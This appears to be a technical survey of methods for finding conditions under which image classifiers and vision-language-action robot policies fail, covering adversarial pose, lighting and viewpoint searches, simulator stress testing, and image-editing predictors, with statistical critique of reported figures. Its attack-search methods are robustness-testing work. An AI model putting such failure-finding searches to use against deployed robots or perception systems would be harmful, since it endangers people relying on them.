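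They then placed each object at random distances, positions and rotations within the camera's view. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly in only 3.09% of these poses, which is the source of the often-repeated finding that it misclassifies 97% of "pose space". Lighting had much less effect. The median object's accuracy differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between bright, medium and dark settings, though with accuracy already near 3%, it could not fall much further in the dark.

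The 97% figure is a share of all poses in the chosen range, with upside-down and distant buses counted as heavily as upright, nearby ones, so it does not measure how often the classifier would fail on a road. The correct answers clustered among objects close to the camera, so a shorter maximum distance would probably have lowered the figure.

Small changes in pose could also cause errors. For poses that the classifier had labelled correctly, the median smallest change that produced a mistake was about 8 degrees of pitch, or a sideways shift of two pixels. These starting poses came from the random search, so some may already have been close to poses that the classifier got wrong.

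The failures carried over to other models. Of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently misclassified, two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, got 99.9% and 99.4% wrong. The object detector YOLOv3, which had different training data, got 75.5% wrong. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence that the failures carried over, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects.

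Training AlexNet on strange poses helped mainly with the objects used in training. Its error rate on random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7% for the 30 training objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% for seven other objects from the same classes.

### Searching over lighting

Light in a room arrives from every direction, so a single lamp angle can't describe it. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) described lighting with spherical harmonics, a set of patterns on a sphere. Any smooth lighting is a weighted sum of these patterns, much as a sound is a weighted sum of sine waves. The first pattern is equal light from all sides, the next three each make one side brighter than the opposite side, and later patterns add finer detail. Liu and colleagues used 49 weights for each of three colours, or 147 in all, and adjusted them using gradients from their own differentiable renderer.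 They left out the finest patterns to keep the search away from unrealistic lighting.

Their search usually needed fewer than ten steps, which took a few seconds. In one example, a classifier that had correctly labelled a T-shirt with 86% probability labelled it a "miniskirt" under the new light. A robot sees an object from different angles as it moves, so they also tested whether the same light would cause errors from other views. Lighting optimised for one view caused errors in 29.4% of views the search had not used, and lighting optimised for five views caused errors in 64.2%.

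The renderer was fast because it assumed matte surfaces, distant lights, and light that bounces only once on its way to the camera. A search that uses it cannot find failures caused by the glint on a metal tool or the light that a red wall reflects onto a white mug.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the search helps with real photographs. They took 500 pictures of oranges while a projector cast different light patterns on them. Classifiers with ordinary training labelled 4.6% of the pictures correctly. Adding 100 rendered images to the training data raised this to 40.4% when the lighting in those images was random and to 65.8% when it was adversarial. The images found by the search were therefore more useful for training than the random ones, although the test covered only one kind of object.

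Hull and colleagues surveyed 28 works on differentiable rendering and adversarial attacks. Fifteen altered textures and five altered poses, but only two altered lighting, which the survey attributes to a lack of tools for controlling light realistically across a whole scene.

### Viewpoints around real objects

A search that needs a purchased 3D model can't test a specific real object, such as the mug on someone's table. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) built its models from photographs instead, using neural radiance fields (NeRFs). A NeRF is a small network that learns the colour and density of each point in a space from pictures with known camera positions. To produce an image from a new viewpoint, the renderer adds up colour and density along the line of sight through each pixel.

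NeRFs are differentiable, but computing the gradients for a whole 400 × 400 image would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Dong and colleagues therefore tried 50 random viewpoints around the current one at each step and moved towards those that increased the classifier's error. This method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a classifier whose weights are secret.

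They searched for a whole region of bad viewpoints, because nobody can put a real camera in exactly the right place. If v is a viewpoint (three rotations and three shifts) and p(v) is a probability distribution over viewpoints, the search maximises

E[L(v)] + λH(p),

where L is the classifier's loss, which is large when the true label has a low probability. H is the entropy of the distribution, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out, and λ sets how much that spread counts. With λ at zero, the viewpoints found for ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 4.6 degrees in yaw. With λ at 0.01 it was 21.6 degrees, and the viewpoint at the centre of the region still caused an error for 98 of 100 objects. A wide region also offers some protection against flaws in the NeRF, since a rendering flaw is unlikely to cause the same mistake from many angles.

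To check this physically, Dong and colleagues photographed eight objects with a phone, ran the search, and filmed each object from around the viewpoint the search had found. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the video frames for seven of the objects and none for the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

They also collected 10,000 rendered images from bad viewpoints into a test set, ImageNet-V. Most of the 40 classifiers they tried scored 70–80% on natural views, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The views were selected to defeat ResNet-50, so the ImageNet-V scores don't show how often classifiers fail in ordinary use. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that the ViewFool search was slow and described bad viewpoints with a single-peaked distribution, although an object may have several separate bad regions.

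### Mapping failures with 3DB

An engineer who finds one bad view still needs to know how large the bad region is and which feature of the scene matters. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB* to answer these questions. The user chooses the objects and the factors to vary, such as pose, zoom, background, texture or blur, and the tool renders combinations of them and records the model's predictions. They used it mostly to measure average performance across many scenes, not to look for the worst one.

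Combining factors exposed failures that a one-factor test would miss. ResNet-18 usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but not when the background was also a particular sunlit mountain scene. 3DB can also trace each pixel to a point on the object's surface, to map how accurate the model is when each part is visible. For a coffee mug, accuracy fell when the inside was in view.

A map like this shows only an association, because a camera that can see into a mug is also looking down on it. Leclerc and colleagues suspected that the contents mattered, since mugs in ImageNet photographs usually hold coffee. They rendered the mug from fixed viewpoints and changed only the liquid. ResNet-18's prediction was the same for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints, and it was most likely to be "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. The liquid was therefore a cause of the changed predictions.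 However, this mug was already hard to classify, as ResNet-18 recognised it only 13.4% of the time in simple poses on a white background.

To test whether these results hold outside the renderer, they modelled a real studio room and real objects. For each object, they chose five renders the classifier got right and five it got wrong, then recreated all ten as photographs in the room, using a phone app to align the camera. The classifier's result on the photograph, right or wrong, matched its result on the render 85% of the time. Because half of the renders were failures, a classifier that got every photograph right would have matched only 50% of the time. Agreement tended to be lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to model.

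### Editing photographs instead of building scenes

Every search so far depends on a 3D model, and modelling a street or the surface of Mars takes a lot of work. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, replaced the renderer with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that can edit a picture according to written instructions. They start from a requirement, such as "if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car must not accelerate", and 100 images on which the tested network meets it. The method then runs in a loop:

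1. The image editor changes one feature that should not matter, such as the colour of the vehicle in front, ten times for each image.
2. The tested network processes the edited images, and the program records each violation of the requirement.
3. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, describes how each failed image differs from its original. The program groups similar descriptions.
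4. The next round tests the most common differences separately, so "colour" might become "green", "blue" and "teal".

Teal was not on the researchers' list, so the loop can find features that nobody thought to test. For the vehicle requirement, a green vehicle led to violations in 39.7% of tests, a blue one in 11.3% and a truck in 10.5%. A green truck led to violations in 25.5% of tests, a lower rate than for the colour green alone.

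Lighting mattered for a different requirement, that a car in the leftmost lane must not steer left. Changing the lighting caused violations in 29.1% of tests, changing a traffic-light pole caused them in 26.7%, and changing both caused them in 51.3%. Mozumder and colleagues conclude that combined changes amplify the weakness, but if the two changes caused violations independently, the expected rate would be 48.0% (1 − 0.709 × 0.733). Most of the joint effect can therefore be explained without an interaction between them.

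An image editor may change more than the instruction specifies, a problem that renderers mostly avoid. If the edit removes the vehicle in front, for example, a requirement that the car not accelerate may no longer apply. Mozumder and colleagues used separate models to check whether each requirement still applied, and found that it did in 93.4% of images on average. The lowest figure was 71.4%, for changes in tree density, although their own inspection suggested that the checking model was wrong in those cases. An instruction such as "change the lighting" also doesn't specify a measurable amount, so edited images can show that some lighting changes cause failures but not, as a renderer can, that a classifier starts to fail with the lamp at 37 degrees.

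### Would people also find these images hard?

One objection to this research is that a person might also struggle to recognise a bus seen from below, or a crude mesh of one. Some views lack the information needed to identify the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) separates unfamiliar views, such as a cushion from an uncommon angle, from accidental ones, such as a painting seen from a direction that hides its structure. An error on an accidental view shows little about the classifier. Dong and colleagues limited their camera positions to keep objects recognisable, but they set those limits by their own judgement.

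In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 people on images of 51 objects, rendered without backgrounds, both upright and rotated. People chose between two labels for each image, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Some trials had no time limit, while others showed the image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds before covering it with a flickering pattern.

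| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With enough time, people recognized the rotated objects easily, so neither the poses nor the synthetic models of the objects can explain the networks' errors. When people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks but made different mistakes. All five networks labelled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matches, while most people recognized it from its overall shape.

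The comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks. Ollikka and colleagues had picked nearly half of the rotated images because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong. On the rest, people were still nearly perfect and the five networks averaged 80.0%. Choosing between two labels may also have helped people, who could look at the image again with both names in mind.

These results answer the objection for rotated objects that are large enough to see easily, but not for every image a search can produce. Many of Alcorn and colleagues' poses put the object far from the camera, and people might fail on some of those too. The share of poses that cause errors depends heavily on the network and the test. Ollikka and colleagues cite a figure of 14.5% for EfficientNet on random poses, far below 97%, from *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas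 and Deny, 2022).

By 2024, the vision-language model Gemini could name rotated objects about as well as people, judging by its score. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024) still found failures in such models through targeted searches. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, they generated misleading 3D changes from single photographs and reproduced them with physical objects.

More recent tests measure more than whether a model can name an object. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source vision-language models detected with 84.2% accuracy whether an object had rotated, but averaged 37.1% and 39.2% on two tasks that required judging how far it had rotated. Guessing would score 33.3% on these tasks, and people scored 93.3% and 88.9%. Proprietary models scored higher but showed the same pattern. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) reports that most models were substantially worse at judging how far a task had progressed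 when the images they had to compare came from different camera views. Both abilities matter to a robot arm, which may need to know how far a mug has turned before it can reach for the handle.

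## Searching simulated environments for conditions in which a robot fails

An image classifier gives a probability for every image, so a search can move toward conditions that lower it. A robot's attempt at a task provides much less information to guide a search. Each image in a rollout depends on the previous action, so a gradient would have to pass through the renderer, the policy and the physics at every step, and there may be hundreds of steps. Many simulators can't compute such gradients, and contact is abrupt in any case, since the gripper either touches the mug or misses it. Someone testing a company's policy may also have no access to its weights. Testers therefore usually treat the rollout as a black box. They choose a condition θ, run the policy and record whether it succeeded.

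That result is noisy as well as coarse. A policy such as π0.5 generates its actions from random starting numbers, so it can succeed once and fail the next time in the same scene. Suppose the true failure rate is 30% with a lamp at 30 degrees and 36% with the lamp at 32 degrees. Measuring the 6-point difference with a standard error of 3 points would take about 490 rollouts at each position, whereas a classifier would need one image at each. Repeating this for 25 inputs would take about 24,500 rollouts for a single step of the search.

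Some methods therefore measure more than success or failure. *AdvNav* (2026) searches over a few settings for fog and lens dust to find conditions that mislead a navigation robot. Along with success or failure, it scores individual actions and how far the robot strays from its route. Other methods compare batches of conditions, so no single result has much influence.

### Optimising for the worst condition

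Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, looked for the worst conditions for four VLAs on LIBERO tasks. They ran separate searches over three kinds of change:

- **Object rotation:** three angles (yaw, pitch and roll), which together allow any orientation.
- **Light:** four numbers, for the position (x, y), radius σ and intensity I of a bright spot. The added light at a point z is I · exp(−‖z − (x, y)‖² / 2σ²), so it fades smoothly with distance from the centre. Limits on these numbers keep the image from becoming completely dark or overexposed.
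- **A picture on the table:** two numbers for the position of an ordinary image, such as a barcode. The image is part of the table's surface, so it never covers an object.

The search tries to maximise

−Σ cos(A_clean, A_adv) + λ · fail.

The first term compares the robot's action at each step with its action in the unchanged scene. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and −1 when they are opposite, so the score rises as the robot's behaviour changes. This score can guide the search before any rollout fails. But a different movement may still succeed, because a robot can often complete a task in several ways. The second term therefore adds a large bonus, λ, when the task fails.

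Liu and colleagues used the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), a standard method for problems without gradients, to maximise this score. CMA-ES draws a batch of conditions from a bell-shaped probability distribution, scores each one, shifts the distribution towards those that scored best, and repeats. It also adapts the distribution's shape. For example, if the highest-scoring lights are both further left and dimmer, the distribution stretches in that combined direction, and the next batch contains more such lights. Each search ran for 50 rounds of ten conditions.

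The table gives average failure rates in per cent over four LIBERO suites. "Random" means conditions drawn without a search.

| Model | Unchanged | Rotation: random | Rotation: search | Light: random | Light: search | Picture: random | Picture: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5 | 56.0 | 83.0 | 38.0 | 63.0 | 33.0 | 71.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 42.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 56.0 |
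| UniVLA | 7.3 | 49.5 | 88.0 | 12.5 | 34.5 | 14.3 | 63.8 |
| π0.5 | 4.0 | 35.0 | 86.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 46.0 |

π0.5 failed 12% of the time when the picture was placed randomly but 46% of the time at positions the search found, so random testing would have missed much of the weakness. Lighting had less effect, and even the worst lights the search found raised π0.5's failure rate only to 12%. This fits the model's high success under new lighting in LIBERO-Plus.

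The rotation results are the most dramatic but also the hardest to interpret, because some of the rotations may change the task. A cup on its side needs a different grasp, and no robot can put something into an upturned bowl. At least part of the weakness was avoidable. After Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 on conditions the searches had found, its worst-case failure rate fell from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotation and from 45.5% to 24.3% for pictures, while its failure rate in the unchanged scenes rose only from 4% to 5%.

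The worst conditions also occupied a small part of the space. Rotations drawn from the final distribution caused π0.5 to fail 98% of the time on the suite that varies spatial arrangement. When Liu and colleagues made that distribution ten times wider, the failure rate fell to 18%, the same as for random rotations. The 98% rate is therefore evidence that bad conditions exist, but a poor estimate of how often a robot would meet them.

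### Finding likely failures in the rain

An engineer may care more about the most probable disturbance that causes a failure than about the worst possible one. Adaptive stress testing searches for probable disturbances that cause failures using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward. Here, the actions are disturbances to the system under test.

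*How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the perception software of a self-driving car. The software uses lidar data, a cloud of points measured with laser pulses, to detect vehicles, track them and predict their paths. At each step the search chooses a disturbance a, which has a known probability p(a). It receives a reward of log p(a) for each step, 0 on reaching a failure, and a large penalty if the scene ends without one. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure earns the highest total reward.

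In a simple test, each lidar point on one vehicle had an independent 10% chance of disappearing. Each additional missing point made a pattern nine times less likely, so the most likely failure was the one with the fewest missing points. The search found that removing 15 points at a single time step was enough to rotate the vehicle's detected orientation by almost 180 degrees, and the software then predicted that the vehicle would drive in the opposite direction. An attack designed for single images removed 112 points, spread over every time step.

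Delecki and colleagues simulated rain in 123 recorded driving scenes. They counted a tracking failure when the software lost a vehicle or misplaced it by more than two metres, and ignored failures that also occurred without rain. In heavy rain, the search found a failure in 51.2% of scenes, compared with 25.1% for random sampling with the same number of trials. In lighter rain, the figures were 31.7% and 22.1%. The search took about 90 minutes per scene and random sampling about 60, so part of the advantage came from extra computing time.

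These percentages are the shares of scenes in which at least one failure occurred in up to 2,000 trials, not the probability that the software fails in rain. Estimating that probability requires further methods, such as importance weighting, which corrects for how a search chooses its samples.

### Searching a learned map of failures

Running thousands of trials per scene is not feasible on a physical arm. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number by collecting a limited set of rollouts, training a network to arrange them on a map, and searching the map instead of the robot's environment.

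The rollouts include changes that the researchers expected to matter, such as a red table or green lighting, and each has a label of success or failure. A neural network converts the camera image and a short description of the change into 512 numbers, called an embedding, which serve as a position on the map. During training, the network learns to predict the label and also to reduce a contrastive loss. For two rollouts at a distance d from each other, this loss is

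- d, if both succeeded or both failed;
- max(0, m − d), if one succeeded and the other failed.

Here m is a chosen margin. With m = 1, two failures at a distance of 0.3 add 0.3 to the loss, so training pulls them together. A success and a failure at the same distance add 0.7, so training pushes them apart until the distance is at least 1. The finished map has regions of failure and regions of success.

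A reinforcement-learning agent then moves around the map, and its reward is

- K_failure / (D + 1) − 5N, at a failure;
- −K_success / (H(D + 1)), at a success.

The two K terms are constants, D is a penalty for distance from known examples, N counts how often the agent has just repeated the same action, and H is the length of the search. The agent earns the most reward by reaching failures close to known examples without returning to the same failure.

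When the agent proposes a new position, the program doesn't run the robot but uses the label of the nearest known rollout as the result. A search can therefore make thousands of moves with very little computation, but it can't detect when the nearest label is wrong for the new position. There is also no guarantee that every position, which is a list of 512 numbers, corresponds to a possible arrangement of table, light and objects. RoboMD's results are therefore predictions that need to be checked, as are those of RoboART, which works from edited images.

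Sagar and colleagues tested the predictions on 500 pairs of rollouts, each with one success and one failure. RoboMD and several vision-language models ranked the two rollouts in each pair, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Method | Lifting a cube | Fitting a square nut | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMD | 82.3% | 84.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 57.4% | 48.6% | 57.0% |
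| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.0% | 36.4% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 32.0% | 24.6% | 57.4% |

RoboMD had learned from the tested policy's successes and failures, while the vision-language models saw at most five examples. The comparison therefore shows the value of data about a particular policy more than the value of the search. The vision-language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

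RoboMD was less accurate on 21 variations missing from its training data, scoring 61%, 68%, 74% and 80% on four combinations of task and policy. With 21 cases, the standard error of the lowest score is about 11 points, so that score may be no better than guessing. On a physical UR5e arm, RoboMD correctly ranked an unfamiliar object, bread, as more likely to cause failure than three familiar ones. A random guess would place the bread correctly a quarter of the time.

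The evidence that the predictions are useful for training is better. A policy for lifting a cube was 67.91% accurate across the tested variations. Fine-tuning it on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised accuracy to 92.83%, using 1.29 gigabytes of data. Fine-tuning on all known failures used 9 gigabytes and reached only 85.48%. The closest comparison is fine-tuning on a different set of three failures, which also used 1.29 gigabytes and reached 75.41%. Adding failures did not always help, since fine-tuning on a set of six reduced accuracy to 64.76%.

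### What RoboMD's theorems establish

Sagar and colleagues also prove three theorems about the search. The first uses a known result on reward shaping, which means adding hints to a reward to speed up learning. If Φ(s) is a number attached to each position s, the hint for moving from s to s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Over a whole path the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only terms for the start and the end. The agent can't gain by detouring to collect hints, so the best strategy stays the same. This argument requires Φ(s) to be a single number, but the theorem sets it equal to the embedding, which is a list of 512 numbers.

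According to the second theorem, the search concentrates near the boundary between success and failure, and can locate it to within ε with a number of queries that grows roughly as 1/ε². The proof assumes that the predicted failure probabilities are accurate and change smoothly across the map, and that the reward includes a bonus for uncertainty, which the reward above doesn't. The third theorem shows that learning is faster if the map reduces two kinds of error in the agent's estimates, but it doesn't prove that the map reduces them.

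The theorems concern how efficiently an agent learns on a map, so they don't guarantee that RoboMD finds real failures. A map with wrong labels would also satisfy the first and third theorems. In one small experiment relevant to the smoothness assumption, Sagar and colleagues reduced a red light in five steps. The embedding moved steadily away from its starting point, and the policy went from failing to succeeding.

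### Collecting many different failures

A search for the worst condition tends to return many versions of the same one. If a policy fails when the camera tilts to the left, CMA-ES will keep returning left-tilted cameras and miss that the policy also fails on shiny tables. Quality-diversity search avoids this by rewarding variety. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) describes the most common version, MAP-Elites, which divides the possible behaviours into the cells of a grid, called an archive, and keeps the highest-scoring solution found so far in each cell.

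In October 2026 Zhao and colleagues applied this approach to VLAs with a method called Q-DEG. It scores scenes by failure rate and sorts them on a grid by how the policy responds to them internally. At the start of each rollout, Q-DEG records the activity in the network layer just before the one that produces actions. It compresses these thousands of numbers to two, which retain about half of the variation, and uses the two as coordinates on a 100 × 100 grid. Two scenes that look different to a person share a cell if the policy's first response to them is similar.

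Each round of the search has four steps:

1. CMA-ES proposes eight scenes, each a vector θ of 25 numbers.
2. Scenes that contradict the instruction go through the repair step described earlier. The search loses points in proportion to the squared size of the repair, which discourages it from proposing invalid scenes.
3. The policy attempts the task four times in each scene. The score is the share of failures, or zero if all four attempts fail.
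4. Each scene goes into its cell, and CMA-ES receives a reward.

The reward in the last step could be the improvement on the best score already in the cell. With four rollouts, however, the score can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, so most new scenes would tie with an old one and earn nothing. Q-DEG instead gives each cell a threshold t, which starts at 0 and rises gradually. A scene with failure rate P earns P − t, and the threshold then becomes

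(1 − α)t + α · max(P, t),

where α is 0.1. Suppose two scenes in a row fall into the same empty cell and both have a failure rate of 0.75. The first earns 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075. The second earns 0.75 − 0.075 = 0.675. Each further scene of this kind earns 10% less than the one before. After eleven of them, another would earn less than a scene with a failure rate of only 0.25 in a cell that the search has not yet visited. The search therefore exploits a weakness for a while and then moves on. If no proposal earns anything, it restarts from a scene in the archive.

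*Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of search to the wording of instructions and keeps the scene unchanged.

### Does variety help?

Zhao and colleagues compared Q-DEG with CMA-ES, which looked only for high failure rates, and with random scenes close to the default. Each method had 3,200 rollouts, enough to test 800 scenes four times each. The researchers counted the scenes in which some but not all of the four rollouts failed. Against two of the three policies, CMA-ES found about as many of these scenes as Q-DEG, but its scenes were more alike. Against π0.5, the most robust policy, Q-DEG found more.

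They also sampled uniformly from the whole permitted range. This produced scenes so far from the default that the policies usually failed on every attempt. On average, uniform sampling yielded no qualifying scenes for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5.

To test whether the scenes were useful, they fine-tuned each policy on its own successful rollouts in those scenes. They held out a fifth of each method's scenes for testing. The table shows π0.5's success rates in per cent.

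| Test scenes | Before | After random (near default) | After random (uniform) | After CMA-ES | After Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default LIBERO | 98.40 | 85.60 | 94.00 | 93.60 | 95.60 |
| From random (near default) | 77.38 | 77.98 | 76.79 | 83.33 | 88.09 |
| From CMA-ES | 54.98 | 49.39 | 60.19 | 69.17 | 58.00 |
| From Q-DEG | 38.03 | 61.82 | 71.67 | 70.45 | 81.81 |

A policy that succeeded 98.40% of the time in the default scenes succeeded only 38.03% of the time in held-out scenes from Q-DEG, and training on Q-DEG scenes raised that to 81.81%. But the test scenes came from the same search as the training scenes, so they may have been similar. On scenes from CMA-ES, training with Q-DEG raised success by only 3 percentage points. Training on scenes from uniform random sampling raised success on the Q-DEG scenes to 71.67%, slightly more than training on scenes from CMA-ES did.

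The benefit varied between policies. On held-out Q-DEG scenes, OpenVLA-OFT improved from 47.19% to 69.13%, but π0-FAST improved only from 54.83% to 56.13%. π0-FAST also lost 7 points on the default tasks.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the training on a physical JACO arm, using a version of π0.5 that had learned two bowl-grasping tasks only in simulation. Each policy attempted each task 20 times. An attempt succeeded if the gripper reached around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, so the trials tested finding the bowl more than lifting it. Policies trained with the other methods often moved to the same wrong spot, such as an empty area beside the bowl, while the one trained with Q-DEG moved towards the bowl more consistently.

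### Selecting scenes on noisy scores

Four rollouts are few enough for chance to fill an archive with scenes that aren't especially difficult. If the true failure rate in a scene is 10%, the probability of at least one failure in four rollouts is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34.

About a third of such scenes would therefore have a recorded failure rate of 25% or more and count as finds. π0.5 fails in 1.6% of default rollouts, so if the search had proposed only default scenes, about 50 of the 800 would still have qualified. A count of failing scenes means little until the number expected by chance is subtracted.

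The problem gets worse when a search keeps the highest score it has seen. Suppose 50 scenes fall into one cell and each has a true failure rate of 30%. The probability that a given scene fails exactly three of four trials is 7.6%, but the probability that at least one of the 50 does is 98%. The archive will keep that scene and record a failure rate of 75%. Flageat and Cully warn that, under noise, most entries in an archive can end up being lucky ones like this, because a lucky score is hard to displace.

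The results for π0.5 show signs of this effect. A scene qualified only if at least one of its four rollouts failed, so every qualifying scene had a success rate of at most 75% during the search. When Zhao and colleagues ran π0.5 again in the held-out scenes from near-default random sampling, it succeeded 77.38% of the time. Many of those scenes had probably qualified because of a single chance failure. Failures recurred much more often in the Q-DEG scenes, where π0.5 failed in 62% of the new rollouts.

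The rule that four failures score zero distorts the search in the other direction. If the true failure rate is p, all four rollouts fail with probability p⁴, so the average score is p − p⁴, which is highest when p is about 0.63. A scene in which the policy fails 90% of the time scores 0.24 on average, about the same as one in which it fails 25% of the time. Q-DEG is therefore good at finding scenes of intermediate difficulty, which are useful for training, but it will tend to miss the most dangerous ones.

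New rollouts in the selected scenes correct the inflated scores. Chance influenced which scenes the search selected, but the new rollouts are independent of that selection, so on average they fail at the true rate. In the example above, 40 new rollouts would produce about 12 failures, or 30%. The estimate should exclude the original four rollouts, because including them would raise its expected value to 34%.

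Flageat and Cully build what they call a corrected archive by running every stored solution another 512 times and moving it to the cell where it now belongs. They then calculate the search's results from the new scores. They use the median of the repeated scores, but the average is the right choice when the score is a robot's success or failure, because the median of a list of zeros and ones is nearly always 0 or 1.

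Re-running every solution hundreds of times takes a lot of computation, so other methods are more selective. In adaptive sampling, which Flageat and Cully also review, a new solution must go through as many trials as the one it would replace, and the old one gets another trial each time a new solution competes for its place. In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Lim and Flageat (2023) repair a finished archive by altering its solutions until they reliably belong in their cells, which improved quality and coverage by at least 50%.

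### Finding the point at which an attempt fails

Each of these searches reduces a rollout to one result, even though an arm that never reaches the block has a different weakness from one that drops it just above the target. Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, look for the moment when a rollout can no longer recover, an approach they call failure-boundary learning. Unlike RoboMD's boundary, which separates one condition from another, theirs is a point within an attempt.

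The method uses a digital twin, a simulated copy of the real workspace. Each task is divided by hand into phases such as reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. The simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so a program can measure how far each rollout got. For example, if the four phases count equally and the arm drops the block halfway through carrying it, the rollout's credit is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.625. Actions in the two completed phases receive a reward of 0.625, and those in the carrying phase receive 0. The method converts a reward r to a training signal of 2r − 1, so it mildly reinforces the reaching and grasping (+0.25) and strongly discourages the way the arm carried the block (−1).

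Chen and colleagues tested whether this procedure attributes failures to the right phase. For 192 failed rollouts, they reset the simulator to earlier moments and reran the policy to find when it could no longer recover. The procedure identified the correct phase in 78.1% of cases, compared with 52.1% for always choosing the most common phase.

They then tested the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with a different tablecloth and background, a single lamp to one side, and light reduced from 980 to 560 lux. Over 90 attempts at three tasks, π0.5 succeeded 72.2% of the time (95% interval 62.2–80.4%), compared with 41.1% (31.5–51.4%) before this stage of training, so practice in the simulator clearly helped. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used only success or failure as its reward, reached 67.8% (57.6–76.5%). It had only four fewer successes in 90 attempts, so the real-robot trials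 don't establish that locating the failure added anything. In a separate comparison that changed only the reward, a success-or-failure reward led to slower learning and lower success in simulation.

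## Predicting failures from edited images and generated video

Searching a simulator for failures requires one that resembles the robot's workplace. According to *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), building one can take months for a policy that relies on camera images. Like SeFaR, the paper's method, RoboART, edits photographs instead. It takes pictures from the robot's own camera and edits them with instructions such as "add a person close to the table". It then uses the edited pictures to predict how often the robot would fail under new conditions, without running it in them.

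### How RoboART predicts a success rate

RoboART needs the policy, its success rate under nominal conditions, and images that the robot's cameras recorded at the start of nominal attempts. For each environmental factor it follows five steps:

1. An image editor, Imagen 3, applies the change to nominal images that the policy did not see in training. It produces four versions of each image.
2. A vision-language model compares the four versions with the original and picks the one that best matches the instruction. If none matches, the program discards the image.
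3. The policy's own network converts each edited image into an embedding, and the program measures how far this is from the embeddings of nominal images.
4. The program flags the image as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold τ.
5. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of edited images flagged.

The distance between two embeddings u and v is

1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. An image's score is its average distance from the k most similar nominal images. Using the policy's own embedding makes the prediction specific to that policy. A person beside the table changes many pixels, but a policy that has learned to ignore that part of the picture may produce almost the same embedding as before.

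RoboART sets the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past examples to limit how often new examples of the same kind will exceed a threshold. Suppose a robot succeeds in 65% of nominal attempts and an engineer has 99 spare nominal images. The program sorts their scores from lowest to highest and sets τ at position

(99 + 1) × 0.65 = 65.

The score of a new nominal image is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the enlarged list, and 35 of those places are above τ. The program will therefore flag 35% of nominal images on average and leave 65% unflagged, which equals the known success rate. If it flags 90 of 100 images edited to show a different table height, the predicted success rate at that height is 10%.

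The statistical guarantee covers only the share of nominal images that the program flags. A policy can succeed on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones, so predicting failures with RoboART also requires assuming that anomalies and failures increase together. Only trials on a robot can test this assumption.

### More than 500 trials on a physical arm

Majumdar and colleagues trained two diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually refining random numbers, to grasp objects from a pink mat. They used more than 3,000 demonstrations recorded under fixed lighting. One policy produced detailed joint movements throughout, while the other, a hybrid, could also choose a point for a conventional motion planner to reach. Each succeeded in about 65% of 30 attempts under nominal conditions.

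The researchers then changed twelve factors, one at a time: three colours of light, three colours of mat, four distracting objects, a person close to the table, and the height of the table. They ran each policy at least 20 times per factor, for more than 500 trials in all. The table compares these results with RoboART's predictions from edited images and with predictions from real photographs of the changed scenes.

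| Measure | Hybrid policy | Plain diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Mean error, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mean error, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |

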